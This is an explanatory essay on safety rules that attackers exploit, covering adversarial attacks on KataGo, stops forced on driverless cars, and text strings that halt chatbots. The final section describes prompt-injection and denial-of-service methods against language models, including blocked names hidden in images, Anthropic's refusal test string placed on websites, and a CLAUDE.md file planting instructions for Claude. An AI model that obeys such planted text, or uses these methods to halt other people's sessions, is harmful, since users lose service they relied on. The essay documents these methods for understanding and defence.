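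The new program started with random settings and would have lost every game against a strong opponent. The researchers therefore trained it first against older, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version each time it was winning more than half its games. Crafty's opponents found their winning lines in much the same way.

Training the first attacker took 20.4 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, although it played so badly that amateurs could beat it. It secured one corner and left stray stones around the rest of the board. KataGo surrounded most of the board, then passed without capturing the strays. The attacker also passed, which ended the game. Under the mechanical count, KataGo's territory did not count because the stray stones were still in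 it.

KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move before the end, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and its winning margin at about 135 points on average. It was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudged these games because they were too unlike the ones it had played against itself. The attacker's network, which had trained on such games, predicted their results almost perfectly.

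A human referee would have given these games to KataGo, and some people suspected that it passed early because its settings made it follow human custom. Wang and colleagues had switched those settings off. They also chose scoring rules that were at least as common as any others in KataGo's training, so KataGo had practised under the rules by which it lost. Still, Tony Wang, the paper's first author, wrote in an online comment that the team was looking for attacks that won with "no weird rule technicalities".

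The pass attack also weakened quickly as KataGo searched more, because a small amount of planning was enough to find the mistake. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the attacker won 15% of games with its usual search. Simulating KataGo's own search took much more compute but raised the attacker's win rate to 88%. That rate fell to 8% at 16 visits, and at 32 the attack no longer worked.

### The ban on passing

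Wang and colleagues then wrote a ban on passing into their copy of KataGo. They wanted to check that the early passes were really causing the losses. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, they also wanted to force the next attacker to learn something more interesting. The repaired program chooses a move as follows:

1. KataGo runs its tree search as usual, with passing among the options.
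2. After the search, the rule checks KataGo's legal moves. If any of them lies outside KataGo's own pass-alive territory, the rule sets the probability of passing to zero.
3. The rule also removes every move inside that territory.
4. KataGo chooses from the moves that remain. If none remain, it may pass.

The third step is another ban, added to prevent damage that the second step, the ban on passing, could cause. When KataGo would otherwise pass but can't, it may choose a low-confidence move, such as filling in its own safe territory. Enough of these moves would use up its groups' liberties, and it would eventually lose the groups.

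As in the earlier cases, the rule has a trigger and a response. The trigger is that KataGo has a legal move outside its pass-alive territory, and the response is to block it from passing. The trigger holds for almost the whole game, but the response has no effect until KataGo would otherwise pass.

The pass attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program in the main test, and an appendix reports 1,600 straight losses. Since nothing else about KataGo had changed, this confirmed that it had been losing because it passed early.

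Wang and colleagues also measured how much the repair weakened ordinary play by matching the repaired program against the unrepaired one. The repaired program won 456 of 1,000 games when neither side searched and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. They describe the two programs as about equally strong, but exactly equal programs would usually each win between about 470 and 530 games, so the ban probably did weaken KataGo slightly. The gap is around 30 points on the Elo rating scale used in chess and Go, which is small compared with losing almost every game to the pass attacker.

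The repaired program also keeps playing after a game is clearly won or lost, which human opponents find frustrating. It has to fill in its large territories until they are small enough to count as pass-alive.

### Forcing KataGo to break a seki

The exception that allows a pass cannot apply while a seki is on the board. Suppose KataGo is Black. If Black did nothing, White could capture Black's stones in the seki by playing on both shared points, so those stones are not pass-alive and the shared points are not Black's pass-alive territory. As long as Black can legally play on either shared point, the rule forbids Black to pass. White has no such rule and can pass whenever that is safe. Once KataGo has used up its harmless moves elsewhere, it has to play in the seki and lose its stones.

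Wang and colleagues discovered this when they trained another attacker against the repaired program, starting from an early version of KataGo's own network instead of random settings. The attacker consistently set up seki positions of this kind and beat the repaired program, but it lost to the unrepaired one.

In one published example, KataGo is Black and is to move. Black has a large group across the top of the board, White has two large groups, and none of the three is in danger. The bottom left corner contains a seki with two empty points that neither side should play on. With 128 visits, the unrepaired program passes and eventually wins by 8.5 points. The repaired program, with the same network and number of visits, plays on one of the two points. White can then take the other, capture Black's stones and win by 25.5 points, a 34-point swing caused by the ban.

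This is the simplest form of steering, because the ban worked as written even though passing was the best move. The attacker did not need to be told about the rule, because it could learn to exploit it by training on many games against a program that kept making the same forced mistake.

The evidence that the attacker exploits the rule is strong because the attacker beat the repaired program but not the unrepaired one. If it were simply good at Go, or had found another hole in KataGo's network, it should have beaten both. There is less evidence about how reliable the exploit is. The appendix that describes it gives no win rate, and the printed example uses 128 visits, far fewer than the thousands used in tests of other attacks.

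The 1,000-game matches showed little sign of this because KataGo usually played against itself, and its play wasn't aimed at creating positions where a ban on passing would hurt it. As in the example of paths A and B, ordinary play was a poor guide to how much the rule would weaken KataGo against an opponent that deliberately exploited it.

### Why more search did not help

The ban takes effect after the search has finished. The search can still evaluate passing, and in the seki example it correctly finds that passing wins, but the rule then prevents KataGo from playing it. More visits would only make the search favor passing more strongly, without changing the ban.

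More search can even leave KataGo choosing among moves it has barely examined. KataGo prefers the moves its search has visited most, and the search spends most of its visits on whatever looks best. If 120 of 128 visits go to passing and the rule then removes the pass, KataGo has to choose among moves that received only eight visits in total. By this stage of the game, there may be no good move left anyway.

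The mistake begins earlier in the game, when KataGo could still prevent the seki or settle the corner some other way. At that point its search looks ahead to a position in which it passes and wins, because the search doesn't account for the pass being unavailable. KataGo therefore rates the line that leads to the seki as good and may play it.

Search therefore helps against the pass attack but not against the seki attack. KataGo passed early because its network misjudged the position, and a search of 32 visits corrected the error. With the ban on passing in place, KataGo can evaluate the seki perfectly through search and still lose. In matches against the unrepaired program, the repaired one did no better with 2,048 visits than with none, which is consistent with this, although the matches do not show how many of its losses involved seki.

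A search that applied the ban at every future turn could predict the loss if it looked far enough ahead. A narrower ban would also have avoided the printed loss. Wang and colleagues' rule checks where the legal moves are, but not who would win if the game stopped now. If the ban applied only when KataGo was behind on the mechanical count, it would still have blocked the passes that lost to the pass attacker, but it would have let Black pass in the seki example, where Black was winning. The researchers gave a similar check to some simple scripted opponents, which answered a pass with a pass only if that won the game. Whenever the narrower ban applied, though, KataGo would still have to play a move that its search had neglected, and a determined attacker might be able to exploit that.

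### The cyclic attack did not need the ban

The best-known attack on KataGo came from the same project but exploits a weakness separate from the rule, in how KataGo evaluates groups that loop back on themselves. Wang and colleagues found it by training an attacker from random settings against the repaired program. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, and often detects the danger only one move beforehand.

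At 4,096 visits, the cyclic attacker won 95.7% of its games against the repaired program, which had the ban on passing, and 97.3% against the unrepaired one, which did not. It had trained only against the repaired program, so it could have learned to exploit the ban, but removing the ban did not lower its win rate. Removing the ban did eliminate the seki attacker's advantage.

The cyclic attack took much more compute to find than the pass attack and was much harder to stop. Finding it took about 2,200 processor-days, 14% of what KataGo's training had used. Letting KataGo search more reduced the attack's success only slowly. When KataGo used a million visits per move, the attacker still won 82% of 50 games. At ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware, it won 72%.

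Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the attacker's game records and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several other leading Go programs.

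These losses came from the planner's own misjudgement, as Rybka's sacrifices against blockades did. They also need a different repair, because no simple rule identifies the moves that lead to a doomed ring, whereas a programmer can ban passing in a few lines because a pass is a single move.

### Retraining and new attacks

KataGo's developers responded to the cyclic attack by changing its training. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's training games against itself started from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The developers later added positions that online players had found, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo still chose its moves by planning, and the new training was meant to help it judge these positions better.

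The retraining worked against the original attacker. By May 2023 the retrained KataGo beat it in 94% of games without any search, and with KataGo at 32 visits the attacker lost all 50 games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the newer networks. It recovered to a 47% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. One was KataGo's retraining on hand-made positions, which had by then run for longer. Another had nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could resist the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained until it could beat the new KataGo or ran out of computing budget.

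The last defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning that each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. With enough search, the program reached the level of top human players.

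All three defences failed against newly trained attackers:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
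| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. KataGo could normally capture one stone back, but this would recreate an earlier position on the board, which Go's *superko* rule forbids. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains that the blocked recapture brings a whole group of the attacker's stones back to life. Superko is part of the game and binds both players, so it isn't an override rule. KataGo had trained with it, and its network receives a list of the moves that superko makes illegal. The gift is therefore another planning error, and more search makes it rarer.

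The new attackers took much less computing to train than the programs they beat. The gift attacker used 6% as much as its opponent. A fresh attacker trained after the nine rounds used less than 5% as much as the defender and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the repeated training had made KataGo harder to beat when it searched. The attacker from the ninth round, which used 26% as much computing as the defender, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

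Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. But a new attacker could find another version of the ring that the defender had not learned to handle, even though a human would see little difference between the versions. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders, which limited how many versions KataGo could practise against. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding faster ways to generate varied attacks, training against a population of different opponents, or using a defender that keeps learning while attackers probe it.

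### KataGo today

The 2023 and 2024 win rates were measured against older networks. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo*, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to misjudge, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. The rings and the groups around them can differ in size, liberties and eye shape, and several groups can be fighting at once, so there are far too many combinations to cover with examples. A person can often understand the idea from a few examples, but a network needs enough of them to become mostly correct and may still fail on some rare arrangement.

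KataGo remains a standard opponent for testing other programs. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat at tasks, has agents play Go from favourable positions against KataGo version 1.18.2. An agent wins only if KataGo resigns. Two passes in a row do not count as a win, so an agent could not win by luring KataGo into an early pass.

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1. Now Finance's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone handicap and five hours of thinking time in the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The article describes a steady contest over territory with no fierce fighting in the middle of the game, which does not sound like a cyclic attack. The result is better evidence of how much a two-stone start is worth to the best human player than of the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues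 found.

KataGo has also moved to transformers. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, switched its servers to KataGo's strongest transformer network soon after its release and reported much stronger analysis, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The switch to a transformer alone is unlikely to have removed the weakness to cyclic attacks, because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built in 2024 lost 78% of its games to a cyclic attacker. But their transformer trained only on games against itself, without the hand-made cyclic positions that KataGo's developers had been adding since 2022.

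## Driverless cars: rules that force a stop

KataGo's ban on passing forced it to move when it should have done nothing. Driverless cars have rules with the opposite effect. When something seems to be in the way, the car brakes or stays where it is, even if its planner rates a path that keeps going as better. Anyone on the street can try to trigger such a rule, and some attempts use only a cardboard box.

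### The layers of a driving system

The first layer of a driving system is perception, which turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds. The next layer is planning, which *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) divides into three steps. Route planning picks the roads. Behavioural planning makes decisions such as whether to stop, change lane or continue. Local planning turns each decision into an exact path, which a controller follows with the steering and brakes.

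In the software that Wan and colleagues studied, behavioural planning consisted of hand-written rules. Local planning can compare many paths, but a rule that marks the lane as blocked removes all of them. The rule thus overrides the choice of path even though it is part of the planning software. Companies have since moved much more of this work to neural networks, so the 2022 results describe an older design.

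Automatic emergency braking is a separate layer that brakes when the car is closing on whatever is ahead so fast that a collision is near. A car 15 metres from an obstacle and closing at 10 metres a second has a second and a half left. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks* (2023) shows why designers keep this layer independent. It describes an attack on the perception of an adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps a safe distance from the car in front. In the tests, a human driver and emergency braking both helped to prevent hazards after the cruise control had failed.

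Emergency braking usually acts late and hard, then releases when the danger has passed. A cautious rule in the planning software acts earlier and can hold the car for as long as an object stays in the way, so the rule is more useful to someone who wants to block a road.

### Empty lanes that count as blocked

Wan and colleagues looked for harmless objects that would make a car stop or give up a manoeuvre. They allowed only things that could plausibly be there anyway, such as boxes beside the road, parked bicycles, pedestrians on the pavement and cars obeying the traffic rules. They excluded objects in the car's path, since stopping for those is correct.

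Their tool, PlanFuzz, is a fuzzer, a program that tests software by running it on large numbers of automatically varied inputs. An ordinary fuzzer looks for crashes, but here the software runs normally and makes a bad driving decision. The researchers therefore had to define when a stop is wrong. They wrote conditions under which a car should carry on, which they called planning invariants. For example, if every nearby object is stationary and outside the lane, a car following that lane should keep going. PlanFuzz then searches for a violation:

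1. It takes a moment from a simulated drive and adds objects at random.
2. It moves any object that breaks the conditions to the nearest permitted place.
3. It runs the planning code and measures how close the code's internal comparisons came to producing a stop.
4. It keeps the arrangements that came closest, varies and combines them, and tries again.

The measurement in step 3 guides the search, which the final decision can't do because it changes only when the car stops. Starting from drives where the weaknesses were known to occur, PlanFuzz found each one in 46 seconds on average. With random sampling instead of the measurement, the search took about four and a half times as long. A general-purpose fuzzer found none of them in 24 hours.

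The team tested versions 3.0 and 5.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and one version of Autoware, another open-source system. PlanFuzz found nine weaknesses, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Seven of the nine could stop the car permanently. Another could keep it from ever making a necessary lane change, and the last caused an emergency stop.

One weakness in Apollo comes down to arithmetic. The software kept a buffer of 0.4 metres from every stationary obstacle, including obstacles outside the lane. A narrow city lane is 2.7 metres wide. With an object just outside each edge, the space that Apollo considered usable was

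2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres.

Apollo's default car width was 2.11 metres, so it treated the empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, it had no other lane to use. Autoware's buffer was larger than Apollo's, at 1.2 metres.

Apollo also had trouble at four-way stop signs, where it waits for any vehicle that arrived first. Its test for whether a bicycle was in a lane was so loose that Apollo counted bicycles parked off the road and waited for them to leave.

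These are examples of provoking, because the rule forces a stop even though the way is clear. As with KataGo's ban on passing, a better search would not help.

In a simulator, a car running all of Autoware stopped about ten metres before two roadside boxes and was still there half an hour later. The researchers also drove a real car by hand along a marked lane in a car park, with a cardboard box and a bin beside it, and ran Autoware on the sensor recordings. The software produced a decision to stop in every frame. This is good evidence that the rule fires on real sensor data, although Autoware was not controlling the car. It is weaker evidence about commercial robotaxis, whose safety margins are not public. Wan and colleagues mention a video of a Waymo robotaxi that got stuck for more than ten minutes near cones that weren't blocking the road. The car's display showed the surroundings correctly,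 so they suspected that its planning was at fault but could not confirm it.

### Images that a car takes for objects

Wan and colleagues gave the planning software correct information, but an attacker can also give it false information. In 2020, *Phantom of the ADAS*, by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, showed that two driver-assistance systems, the Tesla Model X's and the Mobileye 630, treated briefly displayed flat images as real objects. In one demonstration, a road sign inserted into an advertisement on a digital billboard made Tesla's Autopilot stop the car suddenly.

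According to Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), showing a phantom image for 0.42 seconds was enough to fool the Tesla reliably, and an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye. An earlier version of the research, also called *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), reported that projected images could make a car brake, or steer into the oncoming lane.

Nassi said this was neither a bug nor the result of poor coding (Spencer, 2020, *'Phantom’ menace endangers AV passengers, says study*). An object detector that finds a pedestrian in a picture of a pedestrian has, in a sense, done what it was trained to do. It has no separate check on whether the pedestrian is solid. An emergency brake that also required a lidar or radar reading would be harder to fool.

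The researchers built a detector that examines an object's surface, the light it reflects and whether it makes sense in its surroundings. Its AUC was 0.99, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen phantom as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real object 99% of the time. But AUC doesn't measure how often the detector, at the setting used on the road, would dismiss a real person and cancel a stop that person needed. That error rate matters most here. The detector makes it harder to provoke stops with phantoms, but it may also prevent necessary ones.

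### The cone protest

In July 2023 people in San Francisco began stopping robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, in a campaign started by Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group that opposed the cars. In a video quoted by Fortune (2023), the group complained that robotaxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles. It invited viewers to find a cone and join in, and told them to make sure the car was empty. The group timed its "Week of Cone" to draw attention to a vote scheduled for July 13, when state regulators were to decide whether Waymo and Cruise could expand across the city.

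KQED reported that a car's side lights began flashing orange as soon as the cone was on it, and the car stayed put. Mission Local followed the protesters one night and saw them stop a Waymo and a Cruise within 45 minutes. The protesters said that, in their experience, company staff could arrive in as little as ten minutes. According to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, the car remained stuck until a technician reset it.

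It is less clear which rule the cone triggered. Hope (2023) wrote in *Self-Driving Taxis Targeted by Activists in San Francisco* that the cone confused the sensors. Perhaps the software mistook it for a cone on the road just ahead, a false positive that better perception could prevent. Or perhaps the cone blocked a sensor and the car stopped because it could no longer see properly. That would be a sensible rule, and the weakness would be that the robotaxi had to wait for somebody to be sent, while a human driver would get out and remove the cone.

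The protesters did not need to know which it was, since they could see that the car stopped.

### A game of chicken with a car that always yields

If a car stops for anyone in its path, a pedestrian can stop it without a cone, by stepping into the road. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analysed the interaction between pedestrians and cars as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does.

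The table below uses invented numbers. Either side loses 1 point by waiting. In a collision, the pedestrian loses 1,000 points and the car loses 100. The pedestrian's result comes first in each cell.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 0, −1 | −1,000, −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

The pedestrian should cross if the car will yield and wait if it will keep going. Let *p* be the pedestrian's estimate of the probability that the car keeps going. Crossing has an expected value of −1,000*p* and waiting has a value of −1, so crossing is better only if *p* is below 1 in 1,000.

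A human driver may be drunk, distracted or aggressive, so a pedestrian has good reason to doubt that the driver will stop. If a car has a dependable rule to stop, the chance that it won't is close to zero. In Millard-Ball's model, the pedestrian gives way to the human driver but crosses in front of the self-driving car. According to UC Santa Cruz, he concluded that pedestrians could behave "with impunity". He thought this might encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking, but that slow journeys through busy streets might also put people off self-driving cars.

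Not knowing which cars drive themselves could deter pedestrians from stepping out, but this gives today's robotaxis little protection because their sensors and markings make them easy to recognise. The Drive notes that Millard-Ball acknowledged this uncertainty, since self-driving cars would spread gradually among ordinary ones. If human drivers fail to yield once in a hundred times and self-driving cars never do, then with the payoffs above, a pedestrian who can't tell them apart should wait unless more than 90% of cars are self-driving.

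Another reply is to make the car less predictable. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) argue that a car that always yields can end up making no progress, because pedestrians learn to claim priority every time. They use a model called sequential chicken, in which two road users approach a crossing without signals and repeatedly choose whether to slow down or continue (*Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II*, 2020). The car can gain some bargaining power by accepting a very small risk of collision, or a larger risk of coming uncomfortably close to the pedestrian. This rule is randomised, and it works only if the car really does take the risk.

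Soni and Fox were the first to test the idea with a real automated vehicle and human participants. The model fitted the participants' behaviour well, and the fit suggested that they were trying to protect their personal space as well as avoid being hit. If so, a car might discourage people from stepping out by edging forward, even if it would always stop rather than hit them. The experiment's safety precautions limited how much danger participants could feel, so behaviour on a real street may differ.

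### Robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

Recent cases look more like deliberate obstruction than pedestrian impatience. In Denver, where Waymo launched in September 2026, a man repeatedly pulled up in front of its robotaxis, put cones around them and threw eggs. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) relays press reports of at least 30 egg attacks and about $2,000 in cleaning costs. The cars presumably identified the cones correctly, but they had no way to detect that the man who placed them lacked the authority to close the road.

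Other people have stopped robotaxis to get at the passengers. In January 2026 a man in San Francisco stepped in front of Doug Fulop's Waymo, punched its windows and threatened to kill the three people inside. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Waymo's support staff would not direct the car away while somebody stood nearby. The passengers could not take the wheel. After about six minutes, cheering bystanders distracted the man, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave.

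This is steering, much like the case of the delivery robot on the level crossing. The car correctly detected a person and stopped, but stopping kept its passengers within reach of an attacker. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco* (2026) blames cautious programming and a lack of remote override. But the answer Fulop received suggests that Waymo could direct the car in some way and declined to do so with a person so close.

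In May 2026 another San Francisco passenger, Sherman Watson, spent about ten minutes in a stationary Waymo while two people smashed its windscreen. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that he could not sound the horn or persuade customer service to move the car. In 2025 a man faced charges over four incidents, which allegedly escalated from placing cones on sensors to stamping through windscreens while passengers were inside (Hoodline, 2025).

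At least one passenger in this position did not want the car to drive off. Five men on e-bikes surrounded Anders Sorman-Nilsson's Waymo in Los Angeles and demanded that he open it, then left after about five minutes. He told the New York Times that he felt safe behind the locked doors, and that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet.

Waymo called Fulop's experience a "rare occurrence". Its cars cover about 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, and the known attacks are few by comparison. But news reports are a poor way to count milder exploits, such as a pedestrian stepping out early or a driver cutting in, because people don't report these to the police. Participants in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), an interview study, complained that cautious robotaxis were easy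 for other drivers to cut off, and one said that drivers in Wuhan would not necessarily give way. This fits Millard-Ball's prediction, though a few interviews can't show how common the behaviour is.

### Why the stop is hard to remove

Deleting an exploited line from an engine's opening book does little harm, because the engine can search for a move instead. Removing a car's forced stop could be deadly, because the same stop may save a life next time. A car usually can't tell why somebody is standing in front of it. Even if it could, it should not run over a vandal to spare its passengers a ten-minute delay. Only a serious threat to the passengers would make a risky escape worth considering.

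Manufacturers also have legal reasons for caution. Maclean's pointed out that evidence of a car failing to see a pedestrian, or seeing one and still hitting them, would cause enormous legal problems. Volvo and Google had already promised to accept liability for collisions. A needless stop does a manufacturer much less harm, and some of the delay falls on other road users.

Public authorities have objected to driverless cars both for stopping and for failing to stop. After robotaxis blocked streets during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for rules requiring companies to show that they could keep people moving. That November, California banned Waymo from its freeways. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in one of the incidents behind the ban, a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. A company that taught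 its cars to ignore suspicious cones would have to be very sure that they still obeyed legitimate cones.

Wan and colleagues judged that a patch might fix the one weakness that looked like a programming bug. The other eight came from cautious thresholds or logic, and loosening those could make the car less safe. They suggested safety margins that shrink as the car slows, since a slow car needs less room. In the narrow lane above, a buffer of 0.25 metres on each side would leave 2.2 metres, enough for Apollo's car to drive through slowly. They also suggested detecting suspicious arrangements of roadside objects, though such a detector would also make mistakes.

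Changing what the car does after it stops is a more promising way to protect a passenger under attack. The car could sound its horn, call the police or back away if the road behind is clear. A remote operator could approve the manoeuvre after checking the cameras. Letting any passenger order the car forward would be riskier, because a malicious passenger could use the car to threaten people outside.

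Cities can also deter people from exploiting the rule without changing the car, though the law does not always give them a way to do so. In Denver, the district attorney's office declined to press charges because the eggs had done no damage (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). Officials were still collecting evidence and looking for another legal way to make the man stop.

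## Chatbots stopped by a fixed string

A short piece of text can stop a chatbot. In late 2024, a handful of personal names ended conversations in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In early 2026, people used a string of characters from Anthropic's developer documentation to halt agents built on its Claude models. In both cases, an exact string stopped the session regardless of what the model would otherwise have written.

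### Names that ended a ChatGPT conversation

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT failed to answer when they asked who David Mayer was. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), the chatbot began an answer, then erased it and showed "I'm unable to produce a response." Entrepreneur reported that users could not type another message afterwards. They could only ask for the answer again, which brought back the same error.

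404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, triggered the same error. The names triggered it anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a long conversation. Users also got the error when they spelled "David Mayer" backwards and asked ChatGPT to read it from right to left. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed three more names that users had found: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

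Ars Technica found that the names had no effect in OpenAI's API, which developers use to send requests to the models, or in its Playground, a website for developer tests. This is the best evidence that a filter, not the model, was responsible, because a refusal trained into the model would normally appear there too.

A user on OpenAI's community forum reported in *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name* that ChatGPT understood the name when the user wrote it in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as other characters. The filter was apparently comparing visible text with a list of names. This would also explain why spelling the name backwards failed, because ChatGPT had to write the name the right way round to answer, and the filter could then match it.

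### Where the list came from

The first name on the list was probably Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely stated that he went to prison for bribery. According to his lawyers, Hood had reported the bribes to the authorities himself and was never charged (Fortune, 2023). He threatened to sue, setting a 28-day deadline, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, a reader pointed out about a month after the threat that ChatGPT broke on Hood's name.

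Two of the other names fit the same pattern. Turley wrote in April 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against him and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. He told 404 Media that he had never sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data-protection lawyer, had posted about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete its data about him.

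Some cases don't fit this pattern. Zittrain had made no complaint, and Techdirt found no explanation for Faber. Mark Walters, an American radio host, had sued OpenAI for defamation, yet his name worked normally. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, maintained that the filter existed to prevent false statements about people. Techdirt replied that much of this was speculation. Edwards answered in the comments that OpenAI knew of his reporting and had not disputed it, but a company's silence is weak confirmation. The timing is good evidence for this explanation in Hood's case and fair evidence in Turley's, but the reasons for blocking Zittrain and Faber are guesswork.

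OpenAI first explained the David Mayer block by saying that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It then said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and it lifted the block within days. This confirms that OpenAI had a tool for flagging names, but it doesn't show which David Mayer, if any, the tool was meant to protect. Online guesses centred on David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, who told the Guardian that he had not requested the block. Another candidate was a historian whom officials had once confused with a Chechen militant who used the same name as an alias.

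The filter could not have distinguished between these men in any case. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a student called David Mayer would have been unable to get help sorting a class list.

### A faint name in an image

A user who typed a blocked name ended only their own conversation, but Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, showed how someone could end another person's. He put "David Mayer" in pale, barely legible type inside an image of a maths equation. ChatGPT stopped when it read the image, and a user who had uploaded it for help with the equation might not have known why.

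Goodside's demonstration is a kind of *prompt injection*, in which someone tries to change what a language model does by placing text in material it reads. Most prompt injections work only if the model follows an instruction, but a blocked name stops the chatbot whenever it appears in text that the filter checks. Training the model to ignore hidden instructions therefore might not have helped.

Ars Technica also warned that someone could keep ChatGPT from processing a web page by adding a blocked name to it. It based this prediction on how the filter behaved, not on a test. TechSpot remarked that not everyone would see such blocking as a bad thing. Just over a year later, some website owners tried the same idea on Claude.

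### A guaranteed refusal for developers

Starting with the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's classifiers could interrupt an answer while the model was still writing it. The application might already have shown the user half a sentence, and in 2025 the refusal came without any message to display. Developers had to write code that handled the partial answer, explained the stop to the user and removed the refused message from the conversation.

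To test that code, developers needed to trigger a refusal. They could send a harmful request, but the classifier might not respond the same way every time, so Anthropic published a long string that always triggered a refusal. In *The Refusal String Attack*, clawtom compares it to the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus programs deliberately flag as malware so that people can check their scanner works.

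The string could also come from sources other than the developer. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that it could enter through a document the application had retrieved, a software tool's output or a chat shared by several people. In January 2026 Lizzie Moratti, posting as morattisec, reported that Claude stopped when a user linked to Anthropic's documentation page, which contained the string, and asked what the page was.

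Using the string this way provokes the rule. The rule existed so that developers could test their own software, but it also fired on harmless pages when nobody was running a test. Anyone could read the trigger in the manual, whereas opponents of Crafty and KataGo had needed many games to find a weakness.

### Site owners who wanted agents to leave

The blogger Aphyr was getting a lot of spam produced with language models, and by late January 2026 had added the string to every page of the blog to reduce the spam. When a test page containing the string came up in a Claude chat, the app paused the chat and reported that its safety filters had flagged it.

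Aphyr also found two limits in testing. Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of downloading it again, so a newly added string could take days to have any effect. Claude also seemed to ignore the string in ordinary paragraphs and page headers, and stopped only when the page marked it as computer code. One reader complained that publicising the trick would lead somebody to release a tool that removed the string. Aphyr replied that anyone who wanted to keep the trick secret should ask Anthropic to remove it from the documentation.

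Owners of software projects also used the string. Many projects include an AGENTS.md file with instructions for AI coding agents. The project *no-agents.md* (2025) offers a version that tells agents they are unwelcome. An agent can ignore such a request, and in January 2026 the project added a second file, CLAUDE.md, aimed at Anthropic's agent. One repository's copy, headed *Development process*, contains the test string and tells Claude to count the letter R in it, sleep for that many centuries and not engage after waking up.

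These owners used the string to refuse access. They had not agreed to let agents use their work, and in the project's words, coding agents "don't have a good track record with consent". A written notice works only if the agent, or the person running it, chooses to respect it, but the string stopped Claude regardless of that choice. The project admitted that its files were not airtight.

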